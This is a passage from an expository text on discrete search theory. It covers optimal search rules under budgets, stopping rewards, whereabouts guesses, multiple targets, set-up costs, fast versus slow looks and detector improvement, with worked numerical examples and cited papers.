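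Whether a plan repeats makes little practical difference. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, assume a common factor r and point out that whole numbers k_i can bring the factors as close together as desired. Lidbetter adds that a very close match may require very large numbers. In the three-cell example, 43 looks at A, 6 at B and 8 at C multiply the three indices by 0.000068, 0.000064 and 0.000066. The three factors would be equal, and the plan would eventually repeat every 57 looks, if the detection probability were 0.798 instead of 0.8 for B and 0.699 instead of 0.7 for C, and nobody is likely to know a detection probability that precisely.

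Norris considered how much a searcher loses by following a repeating plan that only approximates the best one. At first, the plan picks the wrong cell only when two cells are almost equally good, so these mistakes do little harm. Mistakes become more frequent and more serious with time, but the search is less and less likely to last long enough for them to matter.

Rounding a detection probability up to 1 is far more dangerous. A searcher who believed that looks at B never miss would look there once and never return. The target is in B and escapes that look with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. In that case the search never ends, so the expected cost is infinite. Norris gives the same warning for two cells when the searcher treats detection in one of them as certain. The danger is smaller if the searcher treats detection in both as certain, because two failed looks are enough for the searcher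 to discover the mistake.

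## Does the rule hold for goals other than finding the target at least cost?

The rule minimises the expected cost of a search that continues until it succeeds, but many searchers have other goals. The owner of the keys may have a train to catch, may decide that a spare set is cheaper than more searching, or may only need to tell a friend which of the two places to try. Under such goals, the best plan may stay the same or start in a different cell.

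The rule still holds, with an adjusted index, when the cost depends on where the target is. For example, a plumber may want to limit the damage from a leak that does twice as much damage per minute under the kitchen as in the cellar. Norris showed that the searcher should multiply each cell's index by the damage rate there, because doubling that rate has the same effect on the expected total as doubling the cell's prior. Clarkson describes a variant, solved by Sweat in 1970, in which each look at cell i multiplies the prize's value by a fraction β_i. The rule then maximises the expected value of the prize if 1 - β_i replaces the cost c_i.

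### The best chance within a budget

If the owner has to leave in five minutes, the goal is the best chance of finding the keys by then. The order of the looks stops mattering, because keys found in the fifth minute are as good as keys found in the first. Only the number of looks at each cell counts. With m_i looks at cell i, the chance of success is the sum over all cells of

p_i [1 - (1 - q_i)^(m_i)].

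Each look adds p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i to the total chance of finding the target. When all looks cost the same, a budget is a number of looks, and the searcher should choose the looks with the largest chances, which come first on the rule's sorted list. Chew proved this in 1967. The same list is best for every budget, so a searcher who doesn't know when time will run out can still follow it. Search theorists call such a plan uniformly optimal. This gives another proof that the rule minimises the expected number of looks. That number is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2, ..., of the chance that the first n looks all fail, and the rule makes every term as small as possible.

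For unequal costs, Kadane used the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistical testing. A statistician must choose which results will count as evidence against a hypothesis. Each result uses up part of a permitted false-alarm rate and adds to the chance of detecting a real effect. According to the lemma, the statistician should choose the results that add the most chance of detection per unit of false-alarm rate. In a search, looks correspond to results, cost to the false-alarm rate, and the chance of success to the chance of detection. Kadane had to extend the lemma because probabilities add up to 1, while the costs of an endless list of looks add up to infinity.

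Under the resulting plan, the searcher makes every look whose ratio of success probability to cost is above a threshold r, makes none whose ratio is below r, and spends the rest of the budget on looks whose ratio is exactly r.

No other set of looks that the budget can cover does better. Let X be this set and let Y be any other set within the budget. Every look in X but not in Y adds at least r to the chance of success per unit of cost, and every look in Y but not in X adds at most r. Since X spends the whole budget, the looks only in X cost at least as much in total as the looks only in Y, so they add at least as much to the chance of success. This argument compares two different sets of looks, unlike the exchange lemma, which compares two orders of the same looks. As before, the searcher can carry out the chosen looks because the ratios fall within each cell.

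With five minutes and a threshold of 0.07, for example, the owner searches the rucksack twice and the desk once. This takes exactly five minutes and finds the keys with probability 0.625, the highest probability possible in that time.

With four minutes, the choice is harder, because only two minutes remain after two searches of the rucksack, and the desk, which is next on the list, takes three.

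| Plan for four minutes | Minutes used | Chance of finding the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the list and stop when the next look doesn't fit | 2 | 0.375 |
| Follow the list, then fill the time with more looks in the rucksack | 4 | 0.469 |
| Search the rucksack once and the desk once | 4 | 0.500 |

The best plan drops the second search of the rucksack, although it has a higher ratio than the search of the desk. Clarkson gives a more extreme example, in which one cell costs 1 to search and another costs 5. If the expensive cell has the larger index and the budget is below 5, a searcher who follows the rule spends the whole budget on a search that is never finished and has no chance of success, whereas one search of the cheap cell would have given some chance.

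Choosing the best set of whole looks is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with objects of different sizes and values. Kadane shows that the difficulty disappears if the searcher can make part of the last look, with the same fraction of its cost and of its chance of finding the target. It also disappears if the searcher can decide at random whether to make the last look, so that the budget holds only on average. Neither is necessary when the budget runs out exactly at the end of a look on the list.

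A searcher who ignores the knapsack problem and follows the list can lose only a limited amount. The best plan made of whole looks does at least as well as the list cut off at the last look that fits, and no better than the list with a partial last look. For the keys and four minutes, these limits are 0.375 and 0.375 + (2/3) × 0.25 = 0.542, and the best plan achieves 0.5. The gap between the limits is never larger than the chance that the first look that doesn't fit would succeed, and that chance shrinks as the search goes on. With twenty minutes the limits are 0.961 and 0.971, so a searcher whose budget covers many looks loses little by using the list.

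The rule can also fail when several people search at once, even if all looks take the same time. Suppose two people have two rounds to search three cells, and only one person fits in a cell at a time. Cell 1 has prior 0.6 and detection probability 0.2, and cells 2 and 3 each have prior 0.2 and detection probability 0.9. In the first round, cells 2 and 3 each have an index of 0.18, and cell 1 has an index of 0.12. If the two people start in cells 2 and 3, they can search cell 1 only once, in the second round, and the other person has to search cell 2 or 3 again, with only a 0.018 chance of success. Their total chance of finding the target is 0.498. If one of them spends both rounds in cell 1 while the other searches cells 2 and 3, it is 0.576. Clarkson reports the general solution, by Song and Teneketzis (2004). With x searchers and d rounds, they compute the first d indices of every cell,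 take the x × d largest, and then schedule those looks so that no two people are in the same cell at once.

### Permission to give up

Ross gave the searcher a reward R_i for finding the target in cell i and the right to stop at any time. Write V for the expected reward minus the expected cost under the best plan from the present probabilities onward. Stopping is worth 0, so V is the larger of 0 and the best value, over all cells, of

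p_i q_i R_i - c_i + (1 - p_i q_i) V_i,

where V_i is the value of V after a failed look at cell i.

Ross proved that when every cell has the same reward R, the searcher should either stop or look in the cell with the largest ratio of detection probability to cost. The proof must rule out plans in which the searcher makes a few looks and then stops without searching this top cell. The last look in such a plan must have an expected reward at least equal to its cost, so its ratio is at least 1/R. The top cell's ratio was at least as large to begin with, and failed looks elsewhere have raised it by at least as much as any other cell's. A look at the top cell is therefore also worth making before the searcher stops, and by the exchange lemma that look can be moved to the front.

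Ross also found that the searcher should never give up if the sum of c_i / (q_i R_i) is below 1, because some look is then always worth its cost, whichever looks have failed so far. If no single look were worth its cost, p_i would be at most c_i / (q_i R_i) in every cell, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum would be at least 1. If every cell has the same reward R, the condition is that R is larger than the sum of c_i / q_i, where c_i / q_i is the expected cost of finding the target in cell i when the searcher knows it is there. For the keys the sum is 2 + 6 = 8 minutes, so an owner who would spend more than 8 minutes to get the keys back should never stop looking.

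The condition is stricter than necessary. The keys search is least promising when the rucksack has probability 1/4 and the desk 3/4, since both ratios then equal 1/8 per minute. If the keys are worth 7.5 minutes, either look alone takes longer than its expected reward. But searching the rucksack and then, if that fails, the desk takes 1 + (7/8) × 3 = 3.625 minutes on average and succeeds half the time, so the expected reward of 3.75 minutes exceeds the average time.

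A searcher who considers only whether the next look is worth its cost may stop too soon, and so may one who considers the next two looks. In one of Ross's examples, the target is worth 100 and each look costs 50. The target is in cell 1 with probability 0.4 and in cell 2 with probability 0.6. A look in the cell that holds the target finds it with probability 1 in cell 1 and 0.65 in cell 2.

| Looks allowed | Best plan that makes at least one look | Expected reward minus cost |
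|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1 | -10 |
| 2 | cell 1, then cell 2 | -1 |
| 3 | cell 1, then cell 2 twice | 2.15 |
| no limit | cell 1, then cell 2 until found | 3.85 |

The first look loses 10 on average. If it fails, the target must be in cell 2, where each look costs 50 and earns 65 on average, a gain of 15. The searcher gets that far only 60% of the time, so allowing one look in cell 2 adds only 9 on average and doesn't recover the loss, but allowing two does.

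Considering more looks always helps in the end. Ross proved that a searcher who follows the rule, and stops only when no plan of up to n further looks is worth making, loses at most

(R - c) × (1 - c / S)^n

compared with the best plan, where c is the smallest cost of a look and S is the sum of c_i / q_i. In the example, this limit is about 0.33 for n = 10.

With two cells, the best policy is not always to stop in a band of probabilities around the point where the two ratios are equal and to search cell 1 on one side of the band and cell 2 on the other. Clarkson cites a counterexample that Kan published in 1974. The likely reason is that near that point the searcher is most unsure where to look but also learns most from a failed look.

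Unequal rewards also change the order of the looks. Ross gives an example with two cells and perfect detection. Cell 1 has probability 3/4, a look there costs 5, and finding the target there earns nothing. Cell 2 has probability 1/4, a look there costs 10, and finding the target there earns 210. Starting with cell 2 gives an expected profit of 210/4 - 10 = 42.5. Starting with cell 1 gives -5 + (1/4) × 200 = 45, so the searcher should look there first despite the lack of reward. With probability 3/4, the searcher finds the target in cell 1 and avoids the look costing 10.

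If the look at cell 1 also costs 10, starting there gives only 40, and the searcher should go straight to cell 2. Cell 1 still has the larger ratio, 0.075 against 0.025, so the rule picks the wrong cell. If the look at cell 2 fails, the target must be in cell 1, but the searcher stops without looking there. Ross's main theorem shows that this is the only way the rule can go wrong with unequal rewards, because either some best plan starts with the cell that has the largest ratio, or no best plan ever searches that cell.

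### A target that may be out of reach

Failed looks can also push the searcher towards stopping if the target may be somewhere that no look can find it, as when the keys may have fallen in the street. Chew added such an unsearchable cell, with prior p_0 and detection probability 0, and replaced the reward for success with a penalty for stopping without the target. A penalty of R and a reward of R lead to the same decisions, because avoiding the penalty is worth as much as earning the reward. Each failed look makes the unsearchable cell more likely, and a searcher who never stops may search forever, so the best plan always ends after a finite number of looks. For an auditor, the unsearchable cell is the possibility that a network has no hidden objective.

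Suppose the keys are in the rucksack with probability 0.4, the desk with probability 0.4 or the street with probability 0.2, and finding them is worth 20 minutes. The looks come in the same order as before. The net gain of a look is 20 minutes times the chance that it finds the keys, minus the time it takes multiplied by the chance that the search reaches it.

| Look | Cell | Chance that the search gets this far | Chance that this look finds the keys | Net gain, in minutes |
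|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rucksack | 1 | 0.2 | 3.00 |
| 2 | rucksack | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | desk | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.90 |
| 4 | rucksack | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | desk | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 6 | rucksack | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| 7 | desk | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 8 | rucksack | 0.275 | 0.013 | -0.03 |
| 9 | desk | 0.263 | 0.025 | -0.29 |

Every later look also has a negative net gain, so the owner should give up after seven looks, or thirteen minutes, when the posterior probability of the street is 0.73. If the street had probability zero, the owner would never give up, because 20 is more than 8.

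Here the owner can read the stopping point off the table, but with many cells it is hard to know how many looks ahead to consider. Chew returned to this problem in 1973, in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, for looks with unequal costs. If the penalty is large enough, it is sufficient to consider as many further looks as there are searchable cells. In Clarkson's statement of the condition, the penalty times q_i must be at least the sum of c_j (2 - q_j) over all searchable cells, for every searchable cell i. In the keys example, 20 × 0.5 = 10 is more than 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, so two looks are enough. Looks 8 and 9 together lose about 0.31 minutes, so the owner should stop after look 7. In Ross's example with the reward of 100, the condition fails for cell 2, because 65 is less than 50 + 67.5 = 117.5, and considering two looks ahead gave the wrong answer.

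The finite number of cells matters here. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) studies an agent who examines research projects one after another, all of which may fail. If the projects differ enough that the agent would never examine them all, the best search may never end. Each failure makes the agent more optimistic about the remaining projects. The paper contrasts this with Weitzman's 1979 model, in which opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and the agent stops once the promising boxes run out.

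### A search that ends in a guess

Sometimes the searcher has to decide where the target is, even if the search hasn't found it. In Clarkson's example, a rescue is planned for a fixed time, and a sensor can sweep a few of the places where a hostage may be before then. If the sensor doesn't find the hostage, the rescuers have to guess where to go. Kadane and Simon call this a whereabouts search, as opposed to a detection search, which has to find the target.

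In 1968 Tognetti solved the simplest case in *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search*. The target is equally likely to be in any of n cells, all looks have the same detection probability, and the searcher has n looks. The detection rule assigns one look to each cell. If all n looks fail, the cells are equally likely again, so a guess has the lowest possible chance of being right. It is better to leave one cell out and guess that cell if the looks fail. With three cells and a detection probability of 1/2, searching each cell once finds the target half the time, and a guess after failure is right one time in three, for a total success probability of 0.667. Searching one cell twice and another once finds the target with probability 0.417. The target is in the third cell with probability 0.333, so guessing that cell raises the total to 0.75.

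The same holds for unequal cells, as Kadane proved in 1971 in *Optimal Whereabouts Search*: the best plan never searches the cell that the searcher will guess. If the searcher is going to guess cell j, the chance of ending up with the right answer is p_j plus the sum, over all the other cells, of

p_i [1 - (1 - q_i)^(m_i)].

The probability of a right answer doesn't depend on the number of looks at cell j. If the target is there, the searcher will answer correctly either by finding it or by guessing cell j, so a look there is wasted.

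In the worked example with three cells, a searcher who follows the rule with a budget of 5 looks at C, B, A and A, and finds the target with probability 0.56. If all four looks fail, A is still the best guess, so the searcher names the right cell with overall probability 0.88. The two looks at A add 0.18 to the chance of finding the target but nothing to the chance of naming the right cell. Using those two units of budget for two more looks at C instead raises the chance of naming the right cell to 0.935.

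For each possible guess, the searcher faces a budget problem in the other cells. The rule solves it when all looks cost the same. Otherwise, it is again a knapsack problem. The searcher solves the problem for every guess and picks the best result. If the cells differ only in their priors, the most likely cell is the best guess, but in other cases it may not be. Suppose cell 1 has prior 0.6 and a look there never misses, while cell 2 has prior 0.4 and a look there succeeds one time in ten. With a single look, the searcher should search cell 1 and, if it is empty, guess cell 2, which is certain to be right. Searching cell 2 and guessing cell 1 if the look fails succeeds with probability only 0.64. Stone and Kadane's *Optimal Whereabouts Search for a Moving Target* extends the method to moving targets, for which the searcher again solves a finite number of detection problems.

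### More than one target

Suppose there are k targets, such as survivors in a building or bugs in a program, and the search ends when a look finds any one of them. Each target is placed independently according to the same priors, and a look at cell i finds each target there independently with probability q_i.

Let F be the chance that the looks so far would have found one particular target. The chance that they have missed all k targets is (1 - F)^k, which is smallest when F is largest, whatever k is. When all looks cost the same, the rule makes F as large as possible after every look, so it is also the best plan for finding one of several targets, even if the searcher doesn't know how many there are.

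With unequal costs, no plan is ahead at every moment, as the four-minute search for the keys showed, and the number of targets affects which plan is best. The natural index is the chance that the next look finds at least one target, divided by its cost. Smith and Kimeldorf (1975), in *Discrete Sequential Search for One of Many Objects*, asked when a simple index of this kind gives the best plan for all possible costs and detection probabilities. They found that it does if the number of targets has a positive-Poisson distribution. This is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, restricted to counts of at least 1. With three or more cells, no other distribution will do. If λ is the parameter of the distribution, the searcher looks next in the cell with the largest value of

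[1 - exp(-λ p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i)] / c_i.

The Poisson distribution is special because, when a Poisson number of targets scatter independently among cells, the numbers in different cells are independent. A failed look in one cell therefore doesn't change the probabilities for how many targets the others hold, and each cell's index depends only on its own history. If exactly two targets exist, however, a failed look in the cellar makes it more likely that the attic has both.

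Assaf and Zamir (1987), in *Continuous and discrete search for one of many objects*, showed that the simple index can fail even with two cells, contrary to Smith and Kimeldorf's conjecture. Their sufficient condition for two cells covers every positive-binomial and positive-Poisson distribution, but not every geometric one. They also showed that this failure does not occur if the searcher can divide time as finely as desired. The ordinary rule then keeps F as large as possible at every moment, as it does with Kadane's partial looks.

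Having to find every target pulls the order the other way. Kimeldorf and Smith treated this goal in 1979 in *Binomial Searching for a Random Number of Multinomially Hidden Objects*, for a searcher who doesn't learn how many targets the looks have found until the search is over. For a positive-Poisson number, the best index is

[exp(λ p_i (1 - q_i)^m q_i) - 1] / c_i.

The best first look can differ among the three goals. Suppose both cells have detection probability 0.8, cell 1 has prior probability 0.75 and costs 2.8 to search, and cell 2 has prior probability 0.25 and costs 1.

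| Goal | Index of cell 1 | Index of cell 2 | First look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the only target | 0.214 | 0.200 | cell 1 |
| Find any one of several (λ = 2) | 0.250 | 0.330 | cell 2 |
| Find all of several (λ = 2) | 0.829 | 0.492 | cell 1 |

With several targets, the chance that the cheap cell holds at least one rises from 0.25 to about 0.46, while the chance for the expensive cell rises only from 0.75 to about 0.90. A searcher who needs just one target therefore does better to look in the cheap cell first. A searcher who needs all of them gives extra weight to the cell that probably holds the most. When λ is small, a second target is unlikely, so both formulas are close to λ times the ordinary index and all three goals give the same search order.

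All these results assume that the searcher knows the priors. Assaf and Zamir asked in 1985 what happens if the priors are uncertain. With a single target, the searcher can replace each prior with its average and follow the rule. With several targets that share the same unknown priors, the best plan can be very different from the classical one, even if the uncertainty is slight. The chance of missing one target depends only on the average priors, but the chance of missing two also depends on how much the priors vary.

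In one example, two cells cost the same to search. Cell 1 has prior 0.6 and detection probability 0.5, and cell 2 has prior 0.4 and detection probability 0.8. For one target, or for two placed independently, the rule starts with cell 2, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 is more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In the extreme case where the searcher knows that both targets are in the same cell, a look at the right cell misses both with probability 0.25 in cell 1 and 0.04 in cell 2. The chance of finding at least one target on the first look is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for cell 1 and 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 for cell 2, so the searcher should start with cell 1.

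Much less is known when someone deliberately hides several targets. Lidbetter solves the problem when looks never miss and the searcher has to find all the targets, and lists as open problems the cases where looks can miss or the searcher needs only some of the targets.

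## What if looks at the same cell are not all alike?

In the problems so far, all looks at the same cell have had the same cost and detection probability. In practice, these often change with repetition. A second search of the desk is quicker if the drawers are already open, and less likely to succeed if the owner checks the same spots again.

Write c_i(k) for the cost of the k-th look at cell i. Write q_i(k) for the chance that this look finds the target if the target is there and the earlier looks missed it. The chance, judged before the search starts, that the k-th look at cell i finds the target is

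p_i × (1 - q_i(1)) × ... × (1 - q_i(k-1)) × q_i(k),

and dividing it by c_i(k) gives the look's ratio. If nothing changes with repetition, this is the same index as before.

### When the ratios never rise

As Clarkson reports, Stone extended Black's area proof to cells whose looks are not all alike in a 1975 book on search theory. The rule still gives a lowest-cost plan if no cell's ratio ever rises from one look to the next. Stone also proved that, under this condition, every lowest-cost plan follows the rule.

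The condition allows the detection probability to rise somewhat from one look to the next, because the searcher needs the later look only when the earlier one has missed, which lowers the later look's ratio of detection probability to cost. If two looks cost the same and the first finds a target in the cell 30% of the time, the second may succeed in up to 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the cases where the first misses.

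Falling detection probabilities satisfy the condition unless the costs fall too, but they can leave the target unfound or make the expected number of looks infinite. Suppose the k-th look has detection probability 1/(k+1)². The chance that all the looks miss a target in that cell approaches 1/2, so a searcher who looks in the right cell forever still fails half the time. If the detection probability is 1/(k+1) instead, the searcher is certain to find the target eventually. But the chance that the first n looks all miss is 1/(n+1), and these chances add up to infinity, so the expected number of looks is infinite. Changing the order of looks doesn't help in either case. Wegener (1980), in *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a plan with finite expected cost to exist, and for a best plan to exist.

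### A poor first look that leads to good ones

The rule can fail when a later look at the same cell has a higher ratio than an earlier one. A common cause is a one-time set-up cost before the first look at a cell. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in cell X or cell Y. X is the space behind a heavy wardrobe, which takes three minutes to move. After that, each look takes one minute and has detection probability 0.5. Y is a thick carpet, where each look takes one minute and has detection probability 0.14.

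The first look at X takes four minutes in all, so its ratio is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The first look at Y has a ratio of 0.07, so the rule starts with Y. The comparison changes if the searcher considers several looks at X together:

| Looks at X | Chance that one of them succeeds | Total minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 5 | 0.0750 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 6 | 0.0729 |
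| 4 | 0.469 | 7 | 0.0670 |

Two looks at X together have a ratio of detection probability to cost of 0.075, which is higher than any ratio for Y, so the searcher should start with X. The order X, X, Y takes 5.375 minutes on average and the order Y, X, X takes 5.4. After three failures the situation is the same under both plans, so they differ by 0.025 minutes in total.

That is a tiny loss, but the rule can do far worse if the searcher counts moving the wardrobe as a separate step. Moving it cannot find the target, so the step has a ratio of zero, while the next look at Y always has a ratio above zero. A searcher following the rule would search the carpet forever and would fail to find the target half the time.

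### The look-ahead index

The table suggests the remedy, which is to give each cell the best ratio that any number of further looks there can achieve. For a cell already searched m times, this look-ahead index is the largest value, over b = 1, 2, 3, ..., of

p_i × [S(m+1) + S(m+2) + ... + S(m+b)] / [c_i(m+1) + c_i(m+2) + ... + c_i(m+b)],

where S(k) = (1 - q_i(1)) × ... × (1 - q_i(k-1)) × q_i(k). Clarkson derives the formula from Kelly's slot-machine argument, so searching the cell with the largest look-ahead index is best whether or not the ratios fall. If they never rise, b = 1 always gives the largest value and the formula reduces to the ordinary rule.

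The look-ahead index of X is still 0.075 if moving the wardrobe counts as a separate look with no chance of success. The searcher then reaches the best ratio in three steps instead of two, but the total chance and total cost are the same.

All the looks at X together succeed with probability at most 0.5, so any run of them that takes seven minutes or more has a ratio of at most 0.5/7, or about 0.071. The first two looks have a ratio of 0.075, so the searcher needs to check only b = 1, 2 and 3.

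A searcher who starts the best run of looks never has a reason to leave partway through. If the whole run has ratio R and no shorter run from the same start has a higher ratio, then the remaining looks together must have a ratio of at least R. For example, after the first look at X fails, the second has a ratio of 0.125. The best plan here is X, X, Y, X and then five looks at Y.

Set-up costs don't complicate the choice between cells, because each belongs to a single cell. Whether a set-up cost still applies depends only on how many times the searcher has looked in that cell. For example, once the wardrobe has been moved, it stays moved while the searcher looks in Y. A cost that the searcher incurs on every move between cells is different, because it depends on where the last look was.

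### One set-up for several cells

A set-up can also serve more than one cell. Suppose a panel takes three minutes to remove and hides cells A and B, each with prior 0.3. Cell C, with prior 0.4, is open. A look takes one minute in A or B and four minutes in C, and looks never miss.

Removing the panel and searching both A and B takes five minutes and succeeds with probability 0.6, a ratio of 0.12. C's ratio is only 0.4/4 = 0.1. The search takes 6.3 minutes on average if it starts with the panel and 6.7 if it starts with C. An index for each cell alone would put C first, because counting the panel's removal time toward either A or B gives that cell a ratio of 0.3/4 = 0.075. This leaves out the time saved on the second cell once the panel is off.

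Kadane and Simon solve such problems in their 1975 report by treating each look as a task that may require other tasks first. Their method finds the set of tasks with the largest ratio of total success probability to total cost, among all sets that the searcher could do first without breaking these requirements. It puts that set at the front of the plan and repeats with the remaining tasks. The theorem requires every task to have some chance of success, so removing the panel must be given a negligible chance. In the ordinary search problem, the only requirement is that looks at the same cell happen in order. Kadane's earlier condition, that the ratios never rise, is then the case in which every best set is a single look.

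Checking every possible set is slow when there are many tasks. If no task has more than one immediate predecessor, as with the panel, Garey's 1973 method finds the best order by repeatedly merging neighbouring tasks. Kadane and Simon (1977), in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems*, prove that a plan is best if and only if their algorithm can find it. Clarkson notes that they assume some finite number of looks at each cell is certain to find a target there. Wegener's procedure doesn't need that assumption, so it can be used when any number of looks might miss the target.

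### Choosing between fast and slow looks

Sometimes the searcher can also choose how to look. A bomb squad can use a dog, which is quick, or a metal detector, which takes longer but misses less. Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2018), in *Fast or Slow*, study a searcher who can make either a fast or a slow look at each cell. A fast look costs c_f and has detection probability q_f. A slow look costs more, c_s, and has a higher detection probability, q_s.

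If the searcher decides in advance which looks at each cell will be fast and which slow, the cells are ordinary cells with changing looks, and the look-ahead index gives the best order. So the difficulty is only in choosing the sequence of modes for each cell. Clarkson and colleagues found two conditions under which one mode is always enough:

- If q_s / c_s is at least q_f / c_f, the searcher never needs a fast look at that cell.
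- If q_f (1 - q_s) / c_f is at least q_s / c_s, the searcher never needs a slow look there.

The proof of the first condition starts with the case where the two ratios are equal. The cell can be treated as a strip that takes c_s minutes to sweep, with the target at a random point on it. A searcher who passes the target notices it with probability q_s. A slow look sweeps the whole strip. A fast look sweeps a random part of it for c_f minutes, so it finds the target with probability q_s c_f / c_s, which equals q_f.

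Two fast looks may waste time by covering the same stretch. An ideal searcher, who can stop sweeping at any moment and later resume at the same point, always covers the least-searched ground and beats every mix of fast and slow looks by at least p c_s / 2 on average. The ideal searcher beats slow looks alone by exactly p c_s / 2, because the only difference is that the ideal searcher stops on finding the target, on average halfway through the last sweep, while a slow look finishes the sweep. So no mix can do better than slow looks alone. If the slow mode has the higher ratio, slow looks alone would still be best even if the fast look were shortened until the ratios were equal. The real fast look takes longer, so it cannot do better than the shortened one.

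The second condition compares a slow look with a fast look made straight after it fails. Suppose a plan uses only fast looks at the cell after some last slow one. Under the condition, the next fast look there has at least as high an index as the slow look, so the searcher can make it immediately afterwards. The fast look has the higher ratio, so swapping the two lowers the expected cost. Further swaps move the slow look later, lowering the expected cost each time, until the slow look's effect on that cost is negligible.

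Suppose a fast look takes one minute and succeeds with probability 0.4, and a slow look succeeds with probability 0.64. The searcher should use only slow looks if they take at most 1.6 minutes. The second condition rules them out if they take at least 4.44 minutes, but for these numbers the limit can be lowered to 2. Two fast looks both miss with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the same as one slow look, so they can replace any slow look that takes at least that long.

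### Why the remaining cases are hard

With slow looks of 1.64 minutes, neither mode is always enough. This is the cell from Clarkson's counterexample to the swap argument, where the other cell takes 2.5 minutes to search and looks there never miss. Clarkson and colleagues give formulas for problems of this kind, and they produce the following plans for different values of the probability that the target is in cell 1:

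| Probability of cell 1 | Best looks up to the search of cell 2 | Average minutes | Average with fast looks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | slow, then cell 2 | 3.720 | 3.800 |
| 0.75 | fast, slow, then cell 2 | 3.583 | 3.655 |
| 0.8 | slow, slow, then cell 2 | 3.459 | 3.532 |
| 0.9 | fast, slow, slow, then cell 2 | 3.132 | 3.175 |

As the probability rises, the best first look changes from slow to fast, back to slow and then to fast again. If the search of cell 2 fails, the target must be in cell 1, and from then on the searcher uses only fast looks. The best mode also depends on the other cells. Clarkson and colleagues give two problems that differ only in cell 2 but have different best modes in cell 1.

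They explain the choice by splitting the value of a look into two parts. The immediate benefit is the chance of finding the target per minute, q / c. The future benefit is how quickly failed looks shift the probability to other cells, measured by -log(1 - q) / c. In the example, the fast mode has the higher immediate benefit, 0.400 against 0.390, and the slow mode has the higher future benefit, 0.623 against 0.511. The immediate benefit matters if the target is in the cell, and the future benefit matters if it is elsewhere, so the fast mode is more attractive when the target is probably in the cell.

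The second measure, -log(1 - q) / c, also suits a searcher with a single cell and a deadline. Clarkson reports Kadane's 2015 result that such a searcher should always use the mode with the largest value of this measure, provided that the last look can stop early when time runs out. The searcher in the example would therefore prefer slow looks when facing a deadline, and fast looks when minimising the average search time in a cell known to hold the target.

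### How much a simple choice of mode loses

Since the exact solution is so complicated, Clarkson and colleagues tested simpler policies on thousands of random problems. In their sampling scheme, the slow mode alone was enough for half of all cells, the fast mode alone for 17%, and neither for the remaining 33%. The policies differ only in how they treat the undecided cells:

- use the fast mode every time;
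- give each cell one fixed mode, after trying every combination and keeping the cheapest;
- use the fast mode when the cell's posterior is above a threshold calculated from the two benefits, and below it use whichever mode gives the lower expected cost.

The table shows how far each policy was above the best expected time when every cell was undecided. The eight cells had equal priors.

| Policy | Two cells, average | Two cells, exceeded in 1% of problems | Eight cells, average | Eight cells, exceeded in 1% of problems |
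|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.40% | 7.05% | 2.24% | 6.70% |
| Best fixed modes | 0.03% | 0.84% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| Threshold | 0.007% | 0.20% | 0.004% | 0.03% |

For two cells, Clarkson and colleagues calculated the best time numerically. That is not feasible for eight cells, so they used the lowest time found by either the policies or a million simulated runs with random sequences of modes. The true loss for eight cells may therefore be slightly larger than the table shows.

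Always using the fast mode does worse when there are more cells, because each cell is then less likely to hold the target, so the future benefit counts for more. The fast mode was the best fixed choice for 91% of undecided cells in two-cell problems, but for only 80% in eight-cell problems.

Trying every combination of modes for eight undecided cells means comparing 2^8 = 256 plans. Clarkson and colleagues also tested a shortcut that ranks the cells by how close they are to needing only the slow mode and compares just nine plans. On average, its time was about 0.1% above the best.

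They also proved limits on the loss from using one mode per cell. For a cell where the searcher always uses the slow mode, the limit is the percentage by which the fast mode's ratio exceeds the slow mode's. In the example this is 0.400/0.390 - 1, or 2.5%, regardless of the priors and the other cell. With three or more modes, they proved a condition under which one mode makes all the others unnecessary. They conjecture that the searcher can also discard any mode that is inferior to one other mode, even if no mode beats all the rest.

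### Improving the detector before searching

A searcher can also spend time making later looks better, for instance by mowing a field before looking for a lost ball. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, studied a searcher with a deadline who can divide time freely between searching and improving. Each cell has a detection rate λ, so searching it for t minutes misses a target there with probability e^(-λt). Time spent improving a cell raises its rate.

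Nakai proved that some best plan does all the improving before any searching. Moving improvement earlier and search later keeps the total time for each the same, and the search then runs at a rate at least as high. With a deadline, delaying the search does no harm.

With one cell, the searcher should maximize the product of the final rate and the remaining time. Suppose the rate starts at 1 and rises by 3 for each minute of improvement. If the deadline is one minute away, the searcher should improve for 20 seconds, which doubles the rate, and then search for 40. This finds the target with probability 0.74, against 0.63 without improvement. If the deadline is 20 seconds away or less, the searcher should start searching at once.

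Nakai's numerical example adds an equally likely second cell, whose rate starts at 2 and rises by 2 for each minute of improvement:

| Deadline, minutes | Improving cell 1 | Improving cell 2 | Chance of success | Chance without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
| 1.0 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.519 | 0.515 |
| 3.0 | 0.663 | 0.170 | 0.942 | 0.872 |

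A searcher can do better by starting with the cell whose detection rate is lower at first but rises more with each minute of search. The benefit is small when time is short. It would also be small if the deadline were very distant, because the searcher would almost certainly find the target anyway.

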